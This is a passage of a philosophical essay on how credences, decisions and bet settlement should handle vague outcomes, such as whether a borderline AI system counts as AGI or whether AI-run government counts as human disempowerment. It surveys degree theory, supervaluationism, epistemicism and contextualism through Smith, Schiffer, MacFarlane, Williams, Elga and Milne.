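The gap is wider for a claim and its negation. The epistemicist can't multiply their credences, because the two are not independent. Exactly one of them is true, so "it is AGI and it is not" gets credence 0 and "it is AGI or it is not" gets 1. Smith's rules give 0.5 to both. Even before the date, when the borderline outcome had a probability of 25%, his forecaster would have had a credence of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 that there would both be and not be AGI.

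Smith defines validity so that "it is AGI or it is not" still counts as a logical truth. People should normally be certain of logical truths and reject contradictions outright, but Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, points out that Smith's formula gives half-confidence in both. Smith could restore the link between logic and belief with a stricter logic, in which a conclusion is never less true than its premise, but then "it is AGI or it is not" would no longer be a logical truth.

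The choice between these rules arises even for somebody who recognises only the values true, borderline and false. Lawry compares supervaluations with the logician Stephen Kleene's truth tables, which also use the minimum for "and". On Kleene's tables, the contradiction is borderline when the system is model 7,000 and false otherwise, so the forecaster's advance credence in it runs from 0 to 0.25. If she is a supervaluationist, her credence is exactly 0, because the contradiction is false on every sharpening.

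Contradictions count heavily against the minimum rule, but it does better with unrelated claims. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, discusses an example in which Tom Cruise steadily gains weight while somebody plucks out his hairs one by one. An onlooker without scales might be 0.6 confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. She should be only 0.36 confident of both, because each guess adds a risk of error. But if she is hesitantly inclined to call him fat and equally inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be just as inclined to call him both.

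MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, makes the same point about a borderline shiny coin and a borderline old one. He adds that an epistemicist must have a very low credence in a long conjunction of independent borderline claims. With ten claims at 0.5 each, it would be about 0.001, which seems too low for somebody who half agrees with each of them. An epistemicist might answer that half agreeing is being half willing to *describe* things that way, which is different from being half confident that the description is true. That answer is harder to dismiss for ten claims than for two, since anyone who thinks descriptions can be wrong ought to worry that at least one of the ten is.

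### A second kind of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer took examples like these to show that there are two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief is the kind people have about whether it will rain tomorrow or where they left their glasses. According to Wright, it measures ignorance, people would still have it if their language were perfectly precise, and it comes with judgments about what is likely. Someone who has it usually thinks she could be better placed to judge. Vagueness-related partial belief has none of these features. A forecaster who has read all of model 7,000's logs may feel drawn to both answers, but she isn't missing any evidence, and it would be odd for her to say that the model is *likely* to be AGI.

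Schiffer exempts this second attitude, ambivalence about a borderline case, from the probability axioms. Standard partial beliefs should multiply because risks of error compound, but he doesn't think such ambivalence is a risk of error. He originally gave ambivalence the same minimum and maximum rules that Smith uses.

Schiffer also has a theoretical reason to want different rules for the two kinds of partial belief. He explains an indeterminate claim, roughly, as one in which somebody in ideal conditions could have a vagueness-related partial belief. His account would be circular if he then explained that belief as the attitude people take to claims they regard as indeterminate. As MacFarlane notes, the different rules are supposed to distinguish the two kinds of partial belief without this circularity.

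On Schiffer's method, the forecaster has a standard partial belief of 0.40 in AGI by the date and 0.35 in its negation. The borderline outcome adds a vagueness-related partial belief of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in each. The four numbers add up to 1, which Schiffer calls a basic law. The 0.40 and 0.125 are strengths of two different attitudes, so on his view their sum, 0.525, isn't the strength of any attitude.

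One of MacFarlane's two objections is that Schiffer's theory has the same problem with penumbral truths as degree theory. A forecaster whose vagueness-related beliefs match the degrees of truth must believe "model 6,000 is AGI and model 7,000 is not" exactly as strongly as she believes that both are AGI.

His other objection is that the rules contradict the basic law. The forecaster's own numbers can show how. Suppose she gives 10% to a clear catastrophe by the end of 2028, 70% to clearly no catastrophe, and 20% to a borderline one of degree 0.5, and treats all this as independent of AGI. Her standard beliefs about a catastrophe are then 0.10 for and 0.70 against, and her vagueness-related beliefs are 0.10 each way. For the claim that there will be both AGI and a catastrophe, the rules give:

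- standard belief in both: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04
- standard belief that there won't be both: 0.35 + 0.70 − 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.805
- vagueness-related belief in both: the smaller of 0.125 and 0.10, which is 0.10
- vagueness-related belief that there won't be both: the larger of 0.125 and 0.10, which is 0.125

The total is 1.07, when it should be 1. MacFarlane's example, about one person's hair and another's height, came to 0.97.

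Schiffer accepted the counterexample and proposed a new rule, under which a person averages her vagueness-related beliefs in the two parts for both "and" and "or". This fixes the example about hair and height, but it doesn't help the forecaster, whose last two numbers both become 0.1125 and whose total is still 1.07. In *Reply to Schiffer*, MacFarlane changed the percentages for hair slightly and got a total of 1.04.

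The averaging rule is odd in its own right. Someone who believes one vague claim to degree 0.8 and an unrelated one to degree 0.2 would have to believe their conjunction to degree 0.5, much more strongly than she believes the second claim alone. MacFarlane argues that the basic law ties the two kinds of belief together but the rules calculate them separately, so nothing keeps the total at 1. He still finds the distinction between the two kinds compelling, but a forecaster could not use it without a worked-out theory.

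Wright also objects that a neurological disorder might give somebody a vagueness-related partial belief that it will snow tomorrow, without making it borderline whether it will snow. Schiffer therefore requires that the person's concept produce the partial belief. But Wright argues that whatever feature of the concept produces the partial belief then seems to be what makes the case borderline, and the belief is only an effect. This threatens Schiffer's explanation of vagueness more than his advice about credences, since partial beliefs caused by vagueness could still follow their own rules.

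### One strength of belief or two?

Smith denies that anybody can have two strengths of belief in the same claim. He takes a degree of belief to be the strength of a person's tendency to act as if the claim were true. It may be both uncertain and vague whether a dog called Fido is dangerous, but when Fido barks you will respond in only one way, such as backing away slowly or running.

Keefe replies that a single action doesn't require a single strength of belief. Adapting an example of Edgington's, she imagines wanting coffee and having no tendency to reach for a drink on the borderline between coffee and tea, however close to coffee it is. Smith could say that she really wants something that is *definitely* coffee. But other people's desires might fade quickly across the borderline cases without vanishing as soon as a drink is borderline, and neither "coffee" nor "definitely coffee" would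 describe what they want. And if somebody choosing a basketball team prefers taller players, her beliefs about who is taller explain her choice, and her credence that a player is "tall" plays no part in it.

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* raises a similar objection with a case in which two rational people have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but decide differently. To see how this might happen, suppose a second forecaster gives 52.5% to clear AGI, 47.5% to clearly no AGI and nothing to a borderline outcome. Smith's formula gives both forecasters 0.525. Both are considering whether to write a book called *The Year AGI Arrived*, which will pay only if nobody can dispute the title, and each thinks it worth writing if the chance of payment is better than even. The second forecaster should write it and the first should not. Smith can correctly say that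 they differ in their credence that AGI will *clearly* arrive, but then the 0.525 doesn't guide their decisions.

Keefe's main criticism is that Smith builds an objective fact into a subjective state. She imagines that Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall a certain man is, but Bob uses the word "tall" slightly more generously, so he is more inclined to call the man tall. It is natural to say that Bob's degree of belief is higher. Two forecasters who had read all of model 7,000's logs might differ in the same way about "AGI". Smith's formula gives both forecasters a degree of belief of 0.5, because it reduces to the claim's actual degree of truth once they know the outcome.

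One reply is that ordinary probability theory also relies on objective truth values, since a person's credence in a claim is her total credence in the outcomes where it is true. Keefe answers that in the ordinary theory people can still weight the outcomes differently. In Smith's theory, two people who know the outcome must have the same credence. To let them differ, the formula would have to use each person's own estimate of the degree of truth. If Bob's estimate for model 7,000 were 0.6 and Cam's were 0.4, their credences in AGI by the date would be 0.55 and 0.50. That change seems sensible, but the credence would then come from the forecaster's judgement rather than from the degree of truth.

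Smith might also offer his formula as an ideal rather than a description of what people believe. Keefe doubts that the number it gives could guide them. Smith thinks it is irrational to bet on a claim known to be borderline, because nobody could settle the bet, but he has no such objection to betting on a coin toss. He would give 0.5 to both claims, so a person has to know where the 0.5 came from before she can use it.

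### What the theories leave open

A forecaster can't determine her credence just by choosing a theory of vagueness, and supervaluationism shows why. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, starts from the principle that nobody should be less confident in the conclusion of a valid argument than in its premise. Consider the argument "Model 7,000 is AGI. Therefore, model 7,000 is clearly AGI."

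If an argument is valid whenever it preserves clear truth, then the argument from "model 7,000 is AGI" to "model 7,000 is clearly AGI" is valid, because a premise that is true on every sharpening is clearly true. The forecaster knows that model 7,000 isn't clearly AGI, so her credence in the conclusion is 0. Her credence in the premise can't be higher, so it must be 0 too. By the same reasoning, her credence that the model is *not* AGI is also 0. She therefore follows Field's rule and assigns a credence of 0.40 to AGI by the date.

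Williams also develops a logic in which an argument is valid only if its conclusion is always true on at least as large a share of the sharpenings as its premise. The short argument is then invalid, because its premise is true on half of the sharpenings and its conclusion on none. A supervaluationist can now match her credence to the share of sharpenings on which a claim is true, which gives 0.5 for model 7,000 and 0.525 for AGI by the date. She gets the same number as Smith but doesn't have to half-believe a contradiction, since "it is AGI and it is not" is true on no sharpening. The drawback is that the logic is unfamiliar, since two conclusions can each follow from a premise when their conjunction does not.

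Even this supervaluationist need not count every sharpening equally. Williams allows that some might deserve more weight because they better fit the facts that give the word its meaning. If the sharpenings that count model 7,000 as AGI had 70% of the weight, her credence in AGI by the date would be 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.575. Williams also mentions accepting both a borderline claim and its negation, which suits people who count a claim as true if it is true on at least one sharpening. Their credences would be 0.65 in AGI by the date and 0.60 in no AGI by then, a total of 1.25.

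Keefe, a supervaluationist, thinks no uniform rule is correct. A person faced with an obvious borderline case of AGI may say that she doesn't know whether it is AGI, that it neither is nor isn't, or that it is "AGI-ish", and supervaluationism is compatible with all of these responses. The share of sharpenings on which the claim is true may sometimes be a useful model of her attitude, but it needn't measure anything in her head. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, also holds that belief itself has borderline cases, so it can be unclear whether somebody believes something at all.

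Degree theory also leaves open how confident to be in a borderline claim. Williams describes an alternative to Smith's account that keeps the same degrees of truth but says the ideal response to a half-true claim is to be disposed to judge it true half the time and false the other half, rather than to hold a steady credence of 0.5. Epistemicists have the least freedom because ordinary probability suits their view well, but they still have to choose *q*.

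A contextualist forecaster should first find out whose standard the question uses. Model 7,000 might count as highly autonomous under a safety tester's standard, which would make her credence 0.65. An investor's standard might be stricter, which would make it 0.40. If she thinks the site is equally likely to use either, her credence is again 0.525. But here the 0.5 in her calculation is an ordinary probability about what the site's staff will do, and she could resolve that uncertainty by asking them.

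## How should one act when it is indeterminate whether an outcome counts as the one feared?

A forecaster can give her credence as a range, but someone deciding whether to pay for protection must either pay or not. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams studies this kind of choice using the example of a man called Alpha, who cares only about what happens to himself.

Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet, a machine imagined by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. It changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, will be Alpha. Alpha knows this, along with every precise fact about the process. A broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha pays about $100. Alpha could instead spend the $100 on a last few nights of partying. He would invest if he were sure he would be Omega, and party if he were sure he would not.

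Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the extra years if he survives, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of clearly surviving and a 50% chance of clearly not surviving, this would be an ordinary gamble. The expected utility of investing would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of rejecting would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest. In the original Cabinet the four payoffs are the same, but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by. He knows only that it is indeterminate whether he survives.

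### Four patterns of behaviour

Williams imagines making Alpha the same offer many times, wiping his memory after each, and sometimes changing the size of Omega's prize. Alpha might behave in any of four ways:

- **Universal acceptance:** he always invests, whatever the prize.
- **Universal rejection:** he never invests, whatever the prize.
- **Threshold:** he invests whenever the prize is above a certain size and never when it is below.
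- **Inconstancy:** he sometimes invests and sometimes doesn't, even when the prize is the same.

In a 2013 draft, Williams argues for inconstancy by ruling out the three alternatives. He assumes that personal identity is what matters in survival, so a selfish person should take account of Omega's welfare if and only if he *is* Omega. He also assumes that classical logic and semantics need no revision, even where indeterminacy isn't a kind of ignorance.

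Suppose Alpha always rejects the offer. He then gives Omega's welfare no weight, and if he is right to do so, the first premise implies that he isn't Omega. But it was supposed to be indeterminate whether he is. Always accepting the offer fails in the same way, since it implies that he *is* Omega.

The case against a threshold is less direct. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer and great importance, and held that identity is by nature a matter of degree. David Lewis replied that if identity can be indeterminate, caring about identity and caring about psychological connectedness can amount to the same thing. Williams (2014) examines this debate in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* and thinks Lewis's approach is the best way to justify a threshold while keeping the first premise. But that approach needs infinitely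 many degrees of truth, which the second premise rules out, so only inconstancy is left.

This argument will persuade only people who already nearly agree with its conclusion. A follower of Parfit rejects the first premise, a degree theorist rejects the second, and an epistemicist doesn't accept that Alpha's case involves anything beyond ignorance. The published paper makes a weaker claim than the draft. It offers the elimination as one reason to take inconstancy seriously, and focuses on how inconstant behaviour could be rational.

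### Where a threshold comes from

For an epistemicist, the two Cabinets pose the same problem, because in both there is an unknown fact about whether Alpha survives. Let *q* be his credence that he is Omega and *x* the utility of the prize. Investing has an expected utility of *qx* − 100(1 − *q*), and rejecting has one of 10*q* − 90(1 − *q*). Investing is better when *qx* is more than 10, the value of the party. The prize must therefore be worth more than 20 if *q* is 0.5, and more than 40 if *q* is 0.25.

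Degree theory gives the same formula, with a degree of truth in place of *q*. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* illustrates this with a bower bird that values blue objects. An object that is blue to degree 0.6 could count as 0.6 of a blue object. Similarly, if Alpha is Omega to degree 0.5, he can count Omega's money at half its value, and he should invest when the prize is worth more than 20.

Williams's own supervaluational model has no such tipping point. Once the prize is worth more than the party, investing is better on every sharpening on which Alpha is Omega, and rejecting is better on all the others. Raising the prize from 15 to 15,000 doesn't change which option is better on any sharpening.

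Supervaluationists don't have to follow him. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, suggests adding up each option's value across the sharpenings and choosing the option with the highest total. In Alpha's case, investing totals *x* − 100 and rejecting totals 10 − 90 = −80, so the threshold for *x* is again 20. Bales leaves open whether one may hedge between sharpenings as one hedges between risks. If so, Alpha can act exactly like an epistemicist with even odds and still deny that there is any hidden fact about his survival.

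### Caprice and Randomize

Williams models Alpha's state of mind as a set of pairs, one for each sharpening, each containing Alpha's credences and utilities on that sharpening. Under a rule called Caprice, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore either invest or reject.

Caprice allows Alpha to choose differently from one occasion to the next but doesn't require it. He could invest every time, or only when the prize is above 500. Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, giving each option a chance equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best. If investing is best on 70% of them, he should have a 70% chance of investing.

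Caprice treats choosing at random differently from tossing a coin. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a small bonus, worth 1, for letting a fair coin decide. If Alpha is Omega, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he would get by investing. If he isn't, it is worth −94, less than the −90 he would get by rejecting. The toss isn't best on any sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. Yet choosing at random gives him the same chances of the same outcomes, without the bonus. Williams finds this puzzling and intriguing, but sees no argument that it is wrong.

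Bales has a counterexample to Caprice, the idea that Alpha may do whatever is best on some sharpening. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet, and After-Alice will come out. Alice can arrange for After-Alice to get either $20,000 or $1, or for her brother Bob to get $100,000 while After-Alice watches. Alice hates Bob, but family duty makes her value his gains as her own whenever she has to watch. If she survives, she ranks Bob's windfall first, the $20,000 second and the $1 last. If she doesn't, she ranks Bob's windfall last and doesn't care how much After-Alice gets, so the $20,000 and the $1 tie for first. Caprice therefore lets her choose the $1, which is absurd when she could choose the $20,000. The natural repair is to exclude any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one sharpening and better than it on none. Williams can accept this repair with very little change to the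 view, and it doesn't affect what Alpha may do.

### Elga's objection

A more serious difficulty arises when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Cancelling leaves him with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Cancelling is better on the sharpenings on which he isn't Omega, so Caprice permits it. But if he had rejected the first offer he would have had +10 or −90, so he has lost 5 either way. An Alpha who randomised independently at each step, at even odds, would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

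Williams's solution is that whenever Alpha acts, he rules out the sharpenings on which that action wasn't best, and from then on he consults only the rest. Investing rules out every sharpening on which he isn't Omega, so he then has to refuse the buyback.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, had already argued against solutions of this kind more generally. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it doesn't, and Bet B does the reverse, so taking both guarantees you $5. You know you will be offered both, one after the other, so refusing both would be irrational, yet each refusal is permissible on its own. You could avoid the mistake by narrowing your credences after refusing the first bet, but then you would be changing your mind about the weather without any new evidence. Or you could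 keep your credences and plan to accept the second bet, but if you care only about money, having made a plan gives you no reason to stick to it. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

In comments on Williams's paper, Elga added a puzzle aimed at Randomize. Alpha may now invest, reject, or accept a few dollars, worth 1, to put off the choice for five minutes. He should obviously wait, since he could do anything later that he could do now, and be slightly richer. But he knows that he will then choose at random, so waiting has the same value as the coin toss, 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, and Caprice therefore forbids it.

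Williams has two replies that he considers stable. The first, incremental hyperplanning, applies the sharpenings to complete plans for every situation Alpha might face, rather than to single choices. On sharpenings where Alpha is Omega, the best plan is to wait and then invest, for +101. On the others, it is to wait and then reject, for −89. All the best plans begin with waiting, so Alpha should wait. He doesn't have to settle on one plan in advance, as long as each action fits a plan that is still open. The drawback is that his present beliefs, desires and options are no longer enough to explain why waiting is rational, although people ordinarily explain actions that way.

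In the second, bolder reply, mind-making, Alpha's choice amounts to a judgement about whether he is Omega, so he forms a new belief, although he knows that he formed it arbitrarily. He also assumes that he will act rationally in five minutes, so he is certain to invest on the sharpenings on which he is Omega and certain to reject on the others. Waiting is then worth +101 or −89, and he should wait.

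Mind-making resembles the narrowing of credences that Elga rejected. Williams answers that Alpha does have new evidence, because Alpha assumes that he acts rationally and then learns what he has done. This would be a terrible way to form beliefs about rain. It is less objectionable in Alpha's case, since no later discovery could show that he had judged wrongly, but he still has to treat the fact that he paid to survive as evidence that he will.

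### An illustration: paying to prevent disempowerment

Imagine a government that expects AI systems to make most of its decisions within ten years, while people still hold every office. It is indeterminate whether this outcome would be human disempowerment, and it counts as disempowerment on half of the sharpenings. The ministers consider disempowerment as bad as losing $100 billion, but they see no loss in the outcome if it isn't disempowerment. Suppose, for simplicity, they know that the outcome will happen unless they pay to prevent it.

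They can choose between two programmes that train officials to do the work without AI. The full programme costs $30 billion and is certain to prevent the outcome. The small one costs $8 billion and has a 70% chance of preventing it. If the outcome is disempowerment, the small programme's expected cost is $8 billion + 0.3 × $100 billion = $38 billion.

| Expected cost, $ billion | If it is disempowerment | If it is not | Average |
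|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Small programme | 38 | 8 | 23 |
| Full programme | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An epistemicist who gives even odds that the outcome is disempowerment should choose the small programme, because it has the lowest average cost. The same is true of a degree theorist who thinks the outcome is disempowerment to degree 0.5, and of a supervaluationist who adds up values in Bales's way. But the small programme isn't the best option on any sharpening, so Williams's rules forbid it, and the ministers must choose at random between spending $30 billion and spending nothing.

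Williams accepts this kind of result. He considers a patient on the borderline between life and death, whom doctors could give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. The cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge if the doctors simply didn't know whether the patient was alive, but his model rules it out if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive.

His defence of the two extremes is that nobody can criticise them from a neutral position. An opposition party that attacked the government for spending nothing would have to assume that the outcome was disempowerment, which is no better supported than the ministers' judgement. But this doesn't show what is wrong with the small programme. The ministers know that it isn't the best option, but people often have good reason to choose such an option when they don't know which of the others is best, which Bales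 notes is a familiar result about uncertainty. The main disagreement is about whether the result also holds for indeterminacy, and a government would want a strong argument that it doesn't before gambling $30 billion.

The ministers' theory of vagueness can also affect how they read their own policy. They might write that an outcome costs $100 billion "if people are disempowered" or "if it is true that people are disempowered". The two versions are equivalent in classical logic, but in *Indeterminate Oughts* Williams points out that they differ for anyone who thinks borderline claims are neither true nor false. On the second version, such a minister would put the loss at zero and spend nothing. A degree theorist could write "to the degree that people are disempowered" and put the loss at $50 billion. The rewording doesn't help Williams's own kind of supervaluationist, because it remains indeterminate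 whether the claim is true.

### Valuing the features instead of the label

The ministers have this problem because they attached the $100 billion to a word. Suppose they drop the word, as Chalmers recommends, and judge the outcome by features such as how often officials would overrule the AI systems. They decide that it is as bad as losing $40 billion.

The $40 billion loss is the same on every sharpening of "disempowerment". Doing nothing costs $40 billion, the full programme costs $30 billion, and the small programme has an expected cost of 8 + 0.3 × 40 = $20 billion. Epistemicists, degree theorists and supervaluationists can therefore all agree that the small programme is best. It remains best for any loss between about $11 billion and $73 billion. The ministers only have to find that they don't care about this borderline for its own sake, and they don't need Bacon's principle that caring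 about a borderline in that way is irrational.

Alpha could escape in a similar way by taking Parfit's advice. If he cared about how many of his memories and plans Omega would have, rather than whether Omega would be him, he could decide that Omega's money was worth half as much to him as his own. His threshold would then be 20, whichever theory of vagueness is right.

The escape is incomplete if it is also indeterminate how much the features matter. Broome, whom Williams follows here, thinks there may be no fact about how much of one good is worth a given amount of another, such as how much art is worth a night's shelter for a homeless person. The same could be true of political control and money. Suppose the acceptable ways of weighing them put the loss anywhere from $5 billion to $90 billion, spread evenly. The small programme is then best on about 73% of the sharpenings, the full programme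 on about 20% and doing nothing on about 8%. Williams's rules no longer forbid the small programme, which is the sensible compromise, but ministers who follow them still have more than a one in four chance of choosing something else.

A list of features also doesn't settle the moral part of disempowerment, such as whether officials had the right to hand over the voters' decisions. Epistemicism treats this as a question about an unknown fact, which might seem to make it the most helpful theory here. But Williams argues that Williamson's version, on which slightly different usage would have moved the boundary, fits moral words badly. If another society applied "permissible" to somewhat different acts but used the word to guide and criticise conduct as we do, we would think it disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that its word meant something else. So the boundary of "permissible"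 doesn't seem to move with usage as Williamson's theory requires.

### Small improvements

Suppose the $30 billion for the full programme would otherwise go to hospitals, and neither use of the money seems better than the other. Now add $10 million to the hospital budget. This is better than the original hospital budget, but it still doesn't seem better than the programme. If the two original uses had been equally good, the extra money would have made hospitals the better option. So neither original use is better and they aren't equal, and the usual conclusion is that they are incomparable.

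Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and vagueness is one of the main challenges to it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the same judgements could arise because "better than" is vague. On a supervaluationist account, hospitals are better on some sharpenings of "better than" and the programme is better on others, and an extra $10 million changes the ranking on very few. None of the three comparisons (better, worse or equal) is clearly true before or after the offer, so the options are in a sense incomparable.

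Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, argue that the options are comparable if epistemicism is true. Either one use of the money is then better or the two are equally good, and the ministers don't know which. When they say that neither is better, they are reporting their ignorance, and the offer of $10 million needn't remove it. Raleigh objects more broadly that the argument depends on already preferring one principle of rational choice to another. The argument assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and concludes that some options can't be ranked, but one could just as well assume that all options can be ranked and conclude that the relation isn't transitive.

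An epistemicist minister can treat the choice as an ordinary gamble. She estimates how likely each use is to be better, and by how much, and compares the expected values. But if the expected values were exactly equal, adding $10 million, or even a penny, to one use should settle the matter, and people who are torn between two such goods usually stay torn. Ruth Chang has stressed this feature of hard choices. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choices under indeterminacy share it, and that his theory predicts it. The epistemicist could say that her credences are imprecise, so a penny is too little to matter, but she would then have to answer Elga's objection to such credences.

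A supervaluationist minister who stays torn between the programme and hospitals can lose money through a series of swaps. She might swap hospitals plus $10 million for the programme, and later swap the programme for hospitals alone, losing $10 million overall. Each swap is an improvement on some sharpening, but the two are not both improvements on any sharpening. Williams's scoring method blocks the second swap, because the first has already ruled out every sharpening on which hospitals alone are better than the programme. An epistemicist avoids the loss just by keeping the same probabilities throughout.

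## Who wins a bet when the outcome is borderline?

Suppose that in 2026 Ruth and Tomas stop arguing about AGI and bet on it. Each gives $1,000 to their friend Leila, who will give the $2,000 to Ruth if there is AGI by the end of 2028 and to Tomas if there isn't. They set no other terms. At the deadline, the best system anyone has built is model 7,000, which runs for a little under five days before it needs help.

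If epistemicism is right, either Ruth or Tomas has won the money Leila is holding, but no investigation will show which. If she splits it, she is certain to give the winner $1,000 too little. If she tosses a coin for it, she is equally likely to give it all to the winner or to the loser.

A supervaluationist will tell Leila that somebody won, but that it is indeterminate who. Each sharpening puts model 7,000 on one side of the line, and the bet has a winner on either side, so "nobody won" is false on every sharpening. Returning the stakes may still be the fairest thing to do, but Leila can't defend it by calling the bet a draw.

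A degree theorist would say that Ruth has won to degree 0.5, which suggests giving her half of the pot. Half of the pot is $1,000, the same amount she would get from a refund, because she and Tomas put in equal stakes. With unequal stakes, the amounts would differ. If Ruth had put in $500 and Tomas $1,500, she would get $500 from a refund and $1,000 from dividing the pot in half.

A contextualist will ask which standard applies. In 2026 people might count five days without help as highly autonomous, but by 2028 they might be so used to such systems that they expect months. Ruth would then win by the standard at signing, and Tomas by the standard at settlement. Most people would probably say that a bet keeps the meaning it had when the parties made it, but that is a view about agreements, and contextualism doesn't imply it. If Ruth and Tomas had bet on what people would *call* AGI in 2028,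 the later standard would apply.

So Leila can't work out whom to pay from any of the theories alone. She also needs a principle that links the status of the claim "Ruth won" to who gets the money, such as that Ruth gets nothing unless she can show that she won. Bettors can supply one in advance by stating a settlement rule, which fixes who gets the money when a bet closes. They don't have to agree about vagueness to do this.

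### What the rule does to the price

A contract pays $1 if there is AGI by the end of 2028. For the forecaster who gives 40% to clear AGI, 35% to clearly no AGI and 25% to model 7,000, the fair price is the one at which she expects neither a profit nor a loss.

If the contract pays only when AGI has clearly arrived, its fair price is 0.40. If it also pays when the outcome is borderline, which has a probability of 0.25, the price is 0.65. If it pays in proportion to the degree of truth, the borderline outcome is worth 50 cents, and the price is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525.

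If the rule refunds the buyer in a borderline case, the price takes one more step to calculate, because the refund equals the price. At a price of *p*, the buyer can expect to receive 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × *p* + 0.35 × 0. Setting this equal to *p* gives 0.75*p* = 0.40, so *p* is about 0.533. This is also her credence in AGI given that the outcome isn't borderline.

The last column of the table shows what happens if she doubles her probability of a borderline outcome to 50% without changing the relative probabilities of the two clear outcomes.

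| Settlement rule | Payment for model 7,000 | Fair price | Fair price if a borderline outcome is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only if clearly true | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Pays unless clearly false | $1 | 0.65 | 0.767 |
| Pays in proportion to truth | 50 cents | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Returns the stake | The price paid | 0.533 | 0.533 |

The prices in the third column range from 40 to 65 cents, although the forecaster's opinion is the same throughout. Anyone who reads market prices as probabilities of AGI could easily mistake a difference between two settlement rules for a disagreement about technology. Only the refund price stays the same when borderline outcomes become more likely, which makes a refund attractive to people who bet to find out whose forecast was better.

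Other rules suit other purposes. A translator might buy the contract as insurance against losing her work. A rule that pays out only for clear AGI would suit her badly, because she could lose most of her clients to model 7,000 and receive no payout.

Many bettors name a judge instead. If the forecaster thinks the judge will call model 7,000 AGI with probability *r*, her price is 0.40 + 0.25*r*. For a strict judge with an *r* of 0.2, her price is 0.45. She can improve her estimate of *r* by reading the judge's earlier verdicts.

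People who choose a rule before they bet therefore have little use for a theory of vagueness, since they can adjust the price to any rule. Choosing a rule afterwards is much harder. If Ruth paid 52.5 cents for a contract with no rule and model 7,000 then arrived, she would get $1 on one reading and nothing on another. She and Tomas could each cite a philosopher for the reading that favored them, but evidence about what they had meant would be more useful to both.

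A theory does matter when the wording depends on it, as it did in the ministers' policy on disempowerment. If the contract pays only "if it is true that AGI has arrived", a supervaluationist who takes truth to be clear truth would pay nothing for model 7,000. Proportional payment also seems to need a theory, because someone has to say how true the claim is.

### Milne's argument for expected truth

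In *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, Milne works out what proportional bets should cost. In an ordinary bet with stake *S* and price *p* per dollar, the buyer gains (1 − *p*)*S* if the claim is true and loses *pS* if it is false. In both cases the buyer's net gain is (*v* − *p*)*S*, where *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Milne keeps this formula but lets *v* take values in between, so the bet pays more the truer the claim is.

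He then uses a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts as fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the forecaster thinks 60 cents a fair price for the proportional contract on AGI. She also prices two simpler tickets in line with her forecast: 40 cents for one that pays $1 if the claim is fully true, and 25 cents for one that pays $1 if it is exactly half true. A bookmaker sells her the contract for 60 cents. He buys from her one "fully true" ticket for 40 cents and half of a "half true" ticket for 12.5 cents. She is now 7.5 cents down, and the rest cancels out:

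- If AGI clearly arrives, she collects $1 on the contract and owes $1 on the ticket.
- If model 7,000 arrives, she collects 50 cents and owes 50 cents.
- If AGI clearly doesn't arrive, she collects nothing and owes nothing.

If her price had been below 52.5 cents, the bookmaker could have made all the trades in reverse. The only safe price is 52.5 cents, which matches the degree of truth she expects, 0.525. Milne proves this in general for Łukasiewicz's logics and concludes that it vindicates a 1968 proposal by Lotfi Zadeh, who developed fuzzy logic. The result also supports Nicholas Smith's formula for credences, at least as a way of pricing such bets.

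For any bet on a single claim, the gain when the claim is true to degree *x* is *x* times the gain if it is fully true plus (1 − *x*) times the gain if it is false. A bet that loses in both of those cases therefore loses at every degree in between, so the proof can use the usual two-valued arguments.

But Milne assumes, without proving it, that borderline bets should pay in proportion to the degree of truth. He acknowledges in a footnote that a distorted scale could also pay more for truer claims. If the contract paid the *square* of the degree of truth, it would pay 25 cents for model 7,000, and the fair price would be 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4625. Milne objects that such prices make poor probabilities, since a claim certain to be true to degree 0.6 would have a price of only 0.36. This is a good reason not to read the price as a probability, but two people could still sign the contract.

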